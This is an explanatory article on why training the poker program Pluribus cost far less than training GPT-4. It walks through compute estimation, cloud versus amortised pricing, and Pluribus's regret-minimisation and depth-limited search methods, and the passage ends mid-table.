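# Why training a game-playing AI can cost far less than training a frontier language model, and what compute budgets reveal

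## What is being compared, and in what units?

Pluribus is a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker better than top human professionals. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), the paper that introduced it, reports that the computing used to produce its strategy would have cost about $144 to rent. GPT-4 is a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, roughly 280,000 times as much.

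The two figures are calculated differently. The Pluribus figure is a rental price, at the reduced rate cloud companies charge for spare machines, while the GPT-4 figure is the value the hardware lost during the run plus the cost of electricity. For frontier models, rental prices are on average about twice as high as estimates made the second way, so pricing GPT-4 as a rental would probably widen the gap. Charging Pluribus the full rental rate would narrow it a little, but no choice of accounting comes close to removing it.

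Pluribus is a game agent, an AI system trained to play only one game or a small family of games. GPT-4 was a frontier language model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developers train such a model first on text and other data, then with reinforcement learning, which works by scoring the model's own attempts.

### What happens in a training run

Both kinds of system store what they have learned as numbers. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input text into a prediction. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion of them. Pluribus stores something closer to a table that lists how often to fold, call or raise in each type of situation in a poker hand.

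At the start, these numbers are arbitrary and the output is useless. A training run is the long computation that improves the numbers. For each training example, the computer measures how good the output is and changes the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved it. This process repeats for days or months. When the run ends, the numbers stop changing and the developer can use the system.

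For a language model, most of the training examples are pieces of human writing, which software first splits into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model processes a passage up to some point and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the passage reads "the kettle began to" and the model gives "boil" a probability of 5%. If the next word in the original text is "boil", the training software adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability a little. Nobody has to label the correct answer because it is already in the text. Developers call this stage pre-training. The knowledge needed to predict the next token well varies with the passage, from basic grammar to some chemistry.

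A game-playing AI can be trained without human writing, and often without records of human games. In self-play, the program improves by playing against copies of itself. Pluribus began by acting at random. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions, computed what the other available actions would have won, and shifted its strategy towards those that would have won more. The examples come from a simulator, software that carries out the rules at machine speed, so the supply lasts as long as someone pays for the computer time. *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros* (Kahn, 2019) explains that games have points and clear winners, which can serve as a reward much as a treat does in training a dog. Because the opponent is a copy of the program, it gets stronger at the same pace.

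Learning from scored attempts is called reinforcement learning, and language models also go through it after pre-training. The model writes several attempts at a problem, such as a coding task. Automatic tests or another grader score them, and the training software makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This resembles self-play more than text prediction, since the model produces its own examples and the score depends on a result. But unlike a game, these tasks have no short set of rules for judging success, so developers need a grader for each kind of task. This stage also depends on pre-training, because a program that started from random output, as Pluribus did, would almost never write working code, and there would be nothing to reward.

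Outsiders can only roughly estimate how much computing this later stage takes. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated OpenAI's spending for 2024, it assumed that the company's first "reasoning" models took between 1% and 30% of the computing used to train the models they were built on.

### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Working out 1.5 × 2.0 + 0.25 takes two FLOP, one for the multiplication and one for the addition. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, Epoch AI gives a range of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower figure is a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOP per second has a similar abbreviation but measures a chip's speed.

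A chip-hour is one processor in use for one hour. The processors are usually GPUs, chips originally designed for computer graphics that do many calculations at once, or TPUs, Google's own chips for machine learning. A hundred chips running for ten hours use 1,000 chip-hours, and so do a thousand chips running for one. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical recent rental price for Nvidia's H100, either costs $2,000. Training Pluribus required no GPUs. It ran for eight days on an ordinary 64-core server, for a total of 64 × 24 × 8 = 12,288 core-hours, close to the 12,400 that Brown and Sandholm report. A CPU core does far less arithmetic in an hour than a GPU, so core-hours and GPU-hours are not directly comparable.

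Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. At 25% utilisation, it performs 0.9 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on these chips. They assume less for reinforcement learning, because the model spends most of that stage generating text, which keeps a chip less busy. They give this lower range as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, which suggests the estimate is quite uncertain. At 5% utilisation, each FLOP costs five times as much as at 25% on the same chip at the same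 rent.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Compared with $144, $1,440 is one order of magnitude larger, $14,400 is two, and $40 million is about 5.4. A factor of two, such as the average difference between rental prices and the other method of accounting, is only 0.3 orders of magnitude. Published figures are sometimes wrong by a whole order of magnitude. For example, Kahn gives Pluribus's training as 128,400 core-hours, ten times the true figure, an error that can be caught with the multiplication above.

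### What counts as superhuman

A game agent is superhuman if it beats the best human players over enough games to make luck an unlikely explanation, a standard that anyone can test. Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against professionals, five at a time from a pool of 13, each of whom had won more than $1 million at the game. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the forced bet that sets the stakes) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Pluribus was probably the better player (the paper reports a p value of 0.028), but the estimate is too imprecise to show by how much, even after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck.

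The other usual evidence is a player's rating on a ladder, which rises after a win, falls after a loss, and changes more when the result is unexpected. In the Elo system used in chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%. An agent whose rating settles above that of every human on the ladder has passed much the same test as winning a match, but against a wider range of opponents.

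Both kinds of evidence concern one game and the opponents available at the time. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top humans, but that people with more practice against them later learned to win. They suggest this happened because the training methods weren't guaranteed to produce a strategy without exploitable weaknesses. Pluribus has no such guarantee in six-player poker either, though its winnings held fairly steady over the twelve days of play.

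A language model has no opponent and no final score. The same model may draft contracts and repair software, and the best human at one task is rarely the best at the other. Testers therefore use many tests, and a model's result on one does not determine its result on another. Epoch AI maintains separate tests for open mathematical problems and for the card game Earthborne Rangers, among others. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists a November 2026 report that tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organisation's own real work. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index, but the index ranks models against each other and does not define a score at which a model becomes superhuman in general.

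So the two prices at the start are for different kinds of achievement. We can ask for the lowest cost at which anyone has beaten professionals at six-player poker, but someone has to choose the tests before we can ask the same about "a model as good as GPT-4".

### Training, development and use

The reported cost of an AI model may cover only the final training run, its entire development, or running it for users. These figures can easily differ by a factor of ten, and reports often conflate them.

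The $144 and the $40 million are both costs in the narrowest sense, covering only the final training run that produced the released system. That run includes pre-training and the model's later training stages, but not the trial runs done to prepare for it.

Development cost also includes experiments, failed attempts and staff. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at about $90 million, rather more than twice that of the final run. Staff pay is additional. Across the four models they examined this way, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, including equity. These figures don't include the full purchase price of the machines, which they put at $800 million for GPT-4. A developer needs that money before it can start, but the hardware keeps most of its value after the run ends.

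The final training run looks even smaller when compared with company accounts. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with each company's total spending on computing for research and development. At OpenAI, final runs made up 9.6% of about $5 billion in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, over one-year periods, they made up 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The OpenAI total is based on investor documents that included a projection for the last quarter, and all three shares have wide margins of error.

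These shares imply that total spending was four to ten times the cost of the final runs, while GPT-4's hardware figures imply little more than twice. Most of the difference is probably due to what each estimate counts. Cottier and colleagues tried to count the work that led to one model. A company's research budget also pays for basic research, models it never releases, and groundwork for the next generation, and outsiders can't tell how much of that spending to assign to each model.

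The compute used in a model's final training run can fall while the total compute used to develop it rises. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 had a smaller final run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably took more compute to develop, including experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

No comparable estimate of development cost exists for Pluribus. The $144 figure would be a poor guess because it excludes salaries and the earlier game-solving work in Sandholm's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which produced most of Pluribus's code.

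Using a model, which the industry calls inference, costs money every time a user asks a question. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to Epoch AI, presumably excluding what Microsoft paid to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Anthropic's computing bill reached $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of that went to serving customers, by the filing's estimate. Even at companies with very large numbers of users, research has been the larger expense.

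Game agents also use compute when they play, and the amount need not track the compute used in training. Many rely on play-time search, which examines possible continuations before each move. Pluribus runs its search on two ordinary processors and takes about 20 seconds per hand when playing against copies of itself. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs for its search in the 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Designers can shift some of the computation between training and play. For example, Brown and Sandholm kept the strategy that Pluribus learned in training coarse enough to fit on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, and used search during play to fill in the detail.

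## How is the cost of a training run estimated?

Brown and Sandholm published how many core-hours it took to train Pluribus and the price of renting them. OpenAI published neither for GPT-4, and for most models, developers publish only part of this information. Epoch AI's database of AI models, for example, records the number of chips for only 860 of its 3,731 entries. An outsider who wants a dollar figure has to estimate how much computing the run took and then choose a price for it, and both steps usually involve some guessing.

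### How much computing

The most direct method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Outsiders have to estimate most of this for GPT-4. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, cites a report that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. The length of the run isn't public, but leading models usually train for two to four months, so this estimate assumes 90 days, or 54 million chip-hours. Utilisation in large runs is typically 30% to 50%, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database. The result is between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

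Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. For MedBERT, a small medical model, the developers reported the chip and the training time but not the number format. Epoch AI thinks the unknown format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

The other method needs no information about the hardware:

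training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. When a language model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is two FLOP. The training software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four FLOP. If the developer trains on the same text more than once, its tokens count each time.

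The rule works well for large models. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues use it to get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. That is about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a detailed count. The rule leaves out part of the work of relating each token to the others in a passage, which grows with the passage's length. Only about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts, so the omission has little effect here.

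The error can be larger for small models. Epoch AI gives the example of the first transformer, the 2017 network whose design most language models still follow. It had 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a layer-by-layer count gives 7 × 10¹⁸. Nearly all of the excess comes from 62 million parameters in a lookup table for tokens, because looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic. Such a table is a tiny part of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

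Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many blocks, or "experts". For these models, the parameter count in the rule is the number of active parameters, meaning those that a single token uses. Using the total parameter count instead overestimates the compute, sometimes by a lot.

The rule is of little use for most game agents. AlphaGo Zero, one of DeepMind's Go programs, ran its network many times to choose each move in its training games, and a count of training examples leaves out those runs. Its network also applied the same parameters at every point on the board, so each parameter was used in far more than two FLOP per position. Pluribus has no neural network, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Chip-hours or core-hours are therefore a better starting point for game agents. They are also more reliable for the reinforcement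 learning stage of a language model, where much of the computing goes into generating attempts.

When an analyst has enough information to use both methods, the results usually agree within a factor of two. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because outsiders using the hardware method usually have to guess utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, who can ask a company for its utilisation records. Counting operations would require details of the model and its data that companies treat as secrets. The European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based method in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. The news site PPC Land reports that the Commission also accepts estimates based on the model's architecture, and that estimates from either method must be accurate to within 30%.

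When neither method is possible, Epoch AI compares a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute it knows, and estimates how much compute would normally produce such scores. These estimates can't be used to study whether more compute leads to better scores, because they are based on the assumption that it does.

### Putting a price on it

If the chip-hours are known, the cloud-price method takes one multiplication:

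cloud-price cost = price per chip-hour × training chip-hours

If only the FLOP are known, the analyst first has to convert them into chip-hours. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Dividing a run's total operations by the number one chip completes in an hour gives the chip-hours needed, and multiplying those by the price per chip-hour gives the cost. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation takes about 7 million chip-hours, which at $2 each cost about $14 million.

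Choosing the price takes more judgement than the arithmetic does. Cottier and colleagues chose a price for each model based on its type of chip, the cloud company its developer most likely used, and a date about two months before the run. They used the price for a three-year commitment, even for runs that lasted weeks, because the quotes they got from cloud companies could be well below the posted prices, and the three-year rate seemed closest to what a large customer would pay.

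Cloud prices include the provider's profit, and many frontier developers own their chips or have private deals. The amortised method treats the developer as an owner and counts only the value the hardware loses during the run. This requires a purchase price, a rule for how fast the value falls, and the number of chip-hours the run used.

The purchase price of a training cluster includes servers and networking as well as chips. Cottier and colleagues found that a complete Nvidia server costs about 1.64 times as much as the GPUs inside it, and they added 23% for the network that connects the servers. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020, and the server factor for that chip is 1.66. Including the server and networking, each A100 therefore cost roughly $30,600, and 25,000 of them cost about $770 million, close to the published estimate of $800 million for GPT-4's cluster.

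The estimate bases the hardware's loss of value on how quickly newer GPUs improve in computing per dollar, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Hardware that is *t* years old is worth its purchase price multiplied by 10^(−0.14*t*), or 72% after one year and 52% after two. The calculation leaves out wear. The 384-GPU cluster that trained BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, had one or two failures a week. Even if every failure had destroyed a GPU, the average GPU would have lasted at least 3.7 years, and Nvidia's warranty covers many such failures.

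The cost of the run is then:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A run that uses the cluster for three months takes up 0.25 of the year's 8,760 hours, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32. The run costs 0.25 × 0.32, or 8%, of what the cluster was worth when the run began. The formula assumes that the cluster loses value linearly. The exact curve gives 7.7% for three months and 28% for a whole year, where the formula gives 32%, so the error is small for runs of normal length.

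Electricity comes on top:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × average share of rated power × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

The rated power has to include the rest of the server. An H100 server with eight GPUs draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs average 75% of their rated power and that cooling and power distribution add 10% in the largest companies' data centres. One H100-hour then uses about 1.05 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs a little over 8 cents, equal to about 4% of a $2 hourly rent.

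### GPT-4 priced several ways

GPT-4's training run ended in August 2022, so under the 90-day assumption it would have begun in May, about 1.75 years after the first buyers received A100s. By then the $800 million of hardware was worth 57% of its price, or about $455 million. Three months of use reduced that value by 8%, or roughly $36 million. Electricity makes up an average of 9% of the amortised total across the frontier models in the study, and adding it brings the cost to about $40 million, the published estimate.

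Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* estimates that the same run cost $78 million, based on cloud prices from the same research team. That works out to about $1.44 per A100-hour over 54 million chip-hours, compared with 74 cents under the amortised method.

Neither figure includes the work that came before the final run. To include it, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, which raises $40 million to about $90 million. The evidence for this factor is thin and comes from older models. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 added 14% to the compute of the main run, but this is a lower limit because it leaves out failed runs and other experiments. About 63% of BLOOM's compute went to its smaller models, implying a factor of 2.7. Meta's team for OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3, estimated the total compute at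 roughly twice that of the main run.

Staff costs are even harder to estimate from outside. Cottier and colleagues counted the listed contributors to each model, 284 for GPT-4, and assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of their time on it, with median full-time pay of $330,000 a year. Much of that pay is equity. Excluding equity lowers the staff share of development cost from 29–49% to 19–33%. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total development cost across the four models they studied, so GPT-4's $90 million hardware cost implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million.

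| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Buying the cluster | $800 million |
| Final run, amortised hardware and electricity | $40 million |
| Final run, cloud price | $78 million |
| Whole development, amortised hardware only | $90 million |
| Whole development with staff and electricity | about $140–190 million |

The best-known figure comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who put the training cost at "more than" $100 million, according to Fortune (2024). This fits the estimates well if he meant the whole development, including salaries. If he meant only the final run, either the estimates are too low or OpenAI counted costs that they leave out, such as buildings, data-centre staff and the purchase of training data.

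### How far the answer moves

The table below prices a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s. The utilisation figures range from 20% to 60%, which Erben and colleagues give as the usual range for language models. The first two prices are one-year contract rates from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The last is Amazon's list price for renting without a commitment, which IntuitionLabs recorded in October 2026.

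| Utilisation | $1.70 an hour (contract, October 2025) | $2.35 an hour (contract, March 2026) | $6.88 an hour (list price, October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $24 million | $33 million | $97 million |
| 40% | $12 million | $17 million | $48 million |
| 60% | $8 million | $11 million | $32 million |

The highest estimate is twelve times the lowest, for the same amount of arithmetic on the same chip. The last column is unrealistic for a frontier developer, since nobody buying millions of chip-hours would pay the list price. But the list price is the easiest to find, and anyone who uses it will overstate the cost. According to SemiAnalysis, most rental business is done under contracts of six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices, and AI companies dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts.

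The contract prices in the table also rose by 38% in five months, when the depreciation rule would have predicted a fall of about 13%. Demand for computing had exceeded supply, and SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. Posted prices also rose for all but the oldest chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median on-demand price for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while the price for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The assumption that hardware steadily loses value may still hold over a decade, but it has predicted prices poorly over the last two years.

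A model's quoted training cost may refer to the original run or to the same computation at later prices on newer chips. An H100 has about 3.2 times the peak speed of an A100, so at equal utilisation GPT-4's 54 million A100-hours would become 17 million H100-hours. That computation would have cost $29 million at the October 2025 contract price and $40 million at the March 2026 price, compared with $78 million on the original hardware.

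Spot prices, the reduced rates for spare machines, also complicate the estimate. At spot prices, Pluribus's training comes to little more than one cent per core-hour, but the provider can take a spot machine back at short notice, and the discount is not guaranteed. In early 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot access to Nvidia's B200 on Amazon's cloud, more than twice the median on-demand price that Sarı found for the newest chips later that year. A run that needs thousands of chips at once for months can't easily use spot machines.

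An owner's costs depend on how long the hardware stays useful. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumed that developers replace their chips after two years and spread the purchase price evenly over that time. On that assumption, a three-month run on an $800 million cluster costs $100 million. With a six-year life, which some cloud companies use in their accounts, it costs $33 million. Cottier and colleagues' estimates are less sensitive to depreciation than this example suggests, because faster depreciation raises the share of value lost during a run but also lowers the hardware's value when the run starts. When they raised the depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, costs rose by 10% on average.

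Two developers disclosed enough to test the methods. For BLOOM, the project's budget and the final run's share of the project's energy use imply a cost of about $1.2 million, compared with an amortised estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million and a cloud estimate of $2 million. In its training log for OPT-175B, Meta recorded $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate of $1.5 million was closer to this than the amortised estimate of $0.7 million. Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised method for frontier models, which seems right for a developer that owns its chips. For a company such as MiniMax, which rents all the computing it uses for research, the rent is the actual expense. The two methods give similar growth rates for frontier costs, at 2.4 and 2.5 times a year, so they are more trustworthy for trends than for single models.

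For models trained on GPUs, the researchers expect the true amortised cost to be between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. That range may be too narrow, because Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports and falls in its least certain category, where the true amount could be 31 times higher or lower. Even at $12 million, GPT-4 would have cost more than 80,000 times as much as Pluribus.

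### Google's chips

Google trains its models on TPUs, which it rented out but did not sell until 2026. Because the chips had no purchase price, Cottier and colleagues made a low and a high estimate. For the low estimate, they took the cost of manufacturing an H100 server and adjusted it for the TPU's speed and release date. For the high estimate, they worked out roughly what Nvidia would have charged for a chip of equal performance. The results for the fourth-generation TPU were about $2,200 and $12,100. The price they used, a little over $5,000, is the geometric mean of these two rough estimates.

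The choice of method can change which model looks more expensive. At cloud prices, Stanford HAI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million to train, well over twice as much as GPT-4. The amortised estimate is $30 million, less than GPT-4's. The cloud figure is what a customer would pay to rent the chips, including Google's profit. The amortised figure is an estimate of Google's own cost, and it relies on a guess about what the chips cost to make. Google paid something much closer to the amortised figure.

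Sale prices for TPUs are starting to appear. In April, Pichai (2026) announced in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that Google would deliver TPUs to a small group of customers for their own data centres. Sales had begun by July, according to Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026), although Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026) quotes Google as expecting most of the revenue in 2027. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* values Anthropic's order of 400,000 Ironwood TPUs at an estimated $10 billion, or $25,000 each. This gives future estimates a sale price to work from, but it can't simply replace the $5,000 in the older estimates, because it is for a much newer chip in a finished rack and includes the sellers' profit.

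### Reading a quoted figure

Anyone who comes across a training cost in a news story or a company announcement can check it with a few questions:

1. Does the amount cover the final run, the whole development, or the purchase of the machines? Does it include salaries?
2. Did the developer own the chips or rent them, and does the estimate use the matching method?
3. How many chip-hours or FLOP lie behind the figure, and did the developer disclose them or did someone infer them? If both chip-hours and a price per hour are available, multiply them.
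4. If the estimate started from FLOP, what utilisation and number format did it assume? For a mixture-of-experts model, did it count only the active parameters?
5. Is the hourly price a list price, a contract price or a spot price, and from which month?
6. Were the chips TPUs? If so, where did the price come from?

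## How did a superhuman poker program cost about $150 to train?

Brown and Sandholm trained Pluribus on Bridges, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh, with computing time from a research allocation. The $144 training cost is their estimate of what a cloud customer would have paid for the same 12,400 core-hours at spot prices, about 1.16 cents each.

Training needed so little computing because it produces only a rough strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. Pluribus works out the details during play, and only for the situations that come up.

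### Learning from regret

The form of self-play that Pluribus uses is called counterfactual regret minimisation. After a simulated hand, the program can calculate what a player's other options would have earned, because it knows the strategy of everyone at the table. For each action in each type of situation it keeps a running total, the regret:

regret of an action = sum over all hands so far of (result of that action − average result of the current strategy)

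The next time the situation comes up, the program ignores actions with negative regret and picks among the others in proportion to their regret:

probability of an action = its regret ÷ sum of all positive regrets

Suppose two players have each put $100 into the pot, and the opponent bets another $100 in the last betting round. Our player has a middling hand and can fold, call, or raise by $300. At first, our player chooses each action with a probability of one third. In the first simulated hand, the opponent is bluffing and would fold to a raise, so calling and raising both win $200. In the second, the opponent has the better hand and would call the raise.

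| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result in hand 1 (average +$100) | −100 | +200 | +200 |
| Regret after hand 1 | −200 | +100 | +100 |
| New probability | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Result in hand 2 (average −$350) | −100 | −200 | −500 |
| Regret added by hand 2 | +250 | +150 | −150 |
| Total regret | +50 | +250 | −50 |
| New probability | 17% | 83% | 0% |

After two hands, the player mostly calls and sometimes folds. The opponent's strategy changes too, because the program updates every player in turn. If our player folds too often, bluffing becomes profitable, the opponent bluffs more, and the regret for not calling rises again.

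In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all these strategies provably approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players alternate seats. With six players, the average is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, and even an exact equilibrium strategy could lose. Brown and Sandholm used the method anyway and judged it by whether the resulting program beat professionals.

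### Getting more from each core-hour

The original form of the method examines every possible sequence of cards and bets on each pass. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so no computer could finish a single pass. Pluribus uses a sampling version. It deals one random set of cards, picks one action for each opponent, and examines all the alternatives only for the player it is updating. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, found that sampling takes more passes, but each requires so little computation by comparison that the strategy can improve much faster.

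Early hands cause another problem because the players act at random and the regrets from those hands stay in the totals. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, give the example of a choice between three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first random pass averages about −333,333, so the two harmless actions get almost identical regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. The better one gains so little on each later pass that the program needs 471,407 passes before it always chooses it. Weighting each pass by its number, so that the tenth counts ten times as much as the first, reduces this to 970. The speedup in poker is much smaller, roughly a factor of three. Pluribus used the weighting for only the first 400 minutes of its eight days of training, because after that the extra multiplications took more time than they saved.

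Pluribus also saved time by not re-examining terrible actions on every pass. After the first 200 minutes, it skipped actions with extremely negative regret in 95% of passes, except in the last betting round or where the action ended the hand. It checked them in the other 5% in case they had become worthwhile. Brown and Sandholm's earlier programs also skipped bad actions, but in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), they suspect that their improvements to the technique made training about twice as fast. They did not measure each technique's contribution in the full six-player game because luck plays such a large part in poker that the experiments would have cost too much.

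### Making the game smaller

Even with sampling, the program can't store a separate strategy for every situation. Abstraction replaces the game with a smaller one by treating similar situations as identical.

The rules allow any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000, but Pluribus chooses from between one and 14 sizes at each decision, all fractions of the pot. That leaves about 665 million action sequences. Training reached only 414 million of them, and Pluribus set aside memory for a sequence only when it first came up, which more than halved the memory it needed.

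Pluribus simplifies the cards in the same way. Ignoring differences that can't matter, such as which suit is which, leaves 169 situations a player can face in the first betting round, about 1.3 million in the second, 55 million in the third and 2.4 billion in the fourth. Pluribus keeps all 169 separate in the first round but sorts the situations in each later round into 200 groups, and the blueprint plays every situation in a group the same way. A ten-high straight may share a group with a nine-high straight. In the last round, the average group covers 12 million situations.

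The size of the table roughly explains how much memory the computer needed. Storing one four-byte number for each of 414 million sequences in each of 200 groups takes about 330 gigabytes, consistent with the paper's "less than 512 GB". With a million groups per round, the table would be 5,000 times larger.

### Searching during play

Pluribus plays directly from the blueprint strategy only in the first betting round. It searches for a better strategy in the other three, because a strategy that treats 12 million situations as identical would not beat professionals.

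Chess programs look several moves ahead and then estimate the value of the position they reach. This doesn't work in poker, because the value of a position depends on how the opponents respond to the player's whole strategy. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will choose each option a third of the time. Every move then has an average value of zero, so the program may as well always play rock, and a real opponent would switch to paper.

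Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, found a way around this that takes little compute. Where the search stops, the opponent chooses among several ways of playing the rest of the hand. Pluribus gives this choice to every player, including itself. The four options are the blueprint and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. If Pluribus considers a strategy that bluffs too much, the simulated opponents can switch to calling more, and the search moves away from that strategy.

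Pluribus also has to avoid revealing its cards through its bets. If it bet only with strong hands, opponents would fold whenever it bet. It therefore computes a strategy for every hand it could be holding, then acts on the one it has. During a search, it distinguishes all the card situations in the current round and sorts those in later rounds into 500 groups. A search takes between one and 33 seconds.

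Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping the search early reduces the computing and memory needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude". They think useful search in the second betting round would otherwise have been infeasible with more than three players in the hand. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, similarly claims that the older techniques could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computing. These are the developers' own estimates, but a smaller test supports them. In a version of two-player poker with only two betting rounds, Brown and colleagues found that searching to the end would have made the problem about 10,000 times larger and the strategy only slightly better.

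### How much cheaper than Libratus?

Libratus, the researchers' earlier program, beat four specialists at two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017, winning by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) puts Libratus's computing at around 15 million core-hours, about 1,200 times as much as Pluribus used.

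That ratio probably compares most of a project with a single training run. In the paper that introduced Libratus, Brown and Sandholm (2017) report about 12 million core-hours in total, including about 3 million for blueprints. The rest included experiments, search during the match, and overnight calculations to fix weaknesses the professionals had found. These figures count only the 14 cores that Libratus used on each 28-core machine. Their shorter conference paper, *Libratus*, gives 25 million core-hours in total and 6 million for the blueprint stage, apparently because it also counts the idle cores.

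Libratus's blueprint took about 240 times as many core-hours as Pluribus's, or about 480 times as many if idle cores are included. The larger number is better for comparing costs, since a customer pays for the whole machine. At 1.16 cents per core-hour, Libratus's blueprint would have cost about $70,000.

The better weighting and skipping explain a factor of about six, if Brown and Sandholm's estimates are right. The remaining factor of 40 to 80 must come mostly from using a much coarser blueprint. Libratus searched mainly in the last two betting rounds, always to the end of the game, so its blueprint had to play the first two rounds well by itself. That blueprint distinguished all 1.3 million card situations in the second round, and used 2.5 million groups in the third and 1.25 million in the fourth. Pluribus needs only 200 groups because its search can start earlier.

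Results from Modicum, an intermediate program, support this explanation. Brown and colleagues built it for two-player poker in 2018, and its blueprint took only 700 core-hours to compute. Against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer poker championship, the blueprint alone lost by 57 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Adding a search that assumed the opponent would stick to one strategy cut the loss to 10 thousandths. When the search instead let the opponent choose among several strategies, Modicum won by 6, give or take 5. Libratus had beaten the same opponent by 63, so Modicum was probably weaker. Accepting a weaker player accounted for some of the saving, but not most of it.

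| Program | Players | Core-hours for the stored strategy | Hardware for search during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby Tartanian8 (2016) | 2 | 2 million | none |
| DeepStack (2017) | 2 | over 1 million | one GPU |
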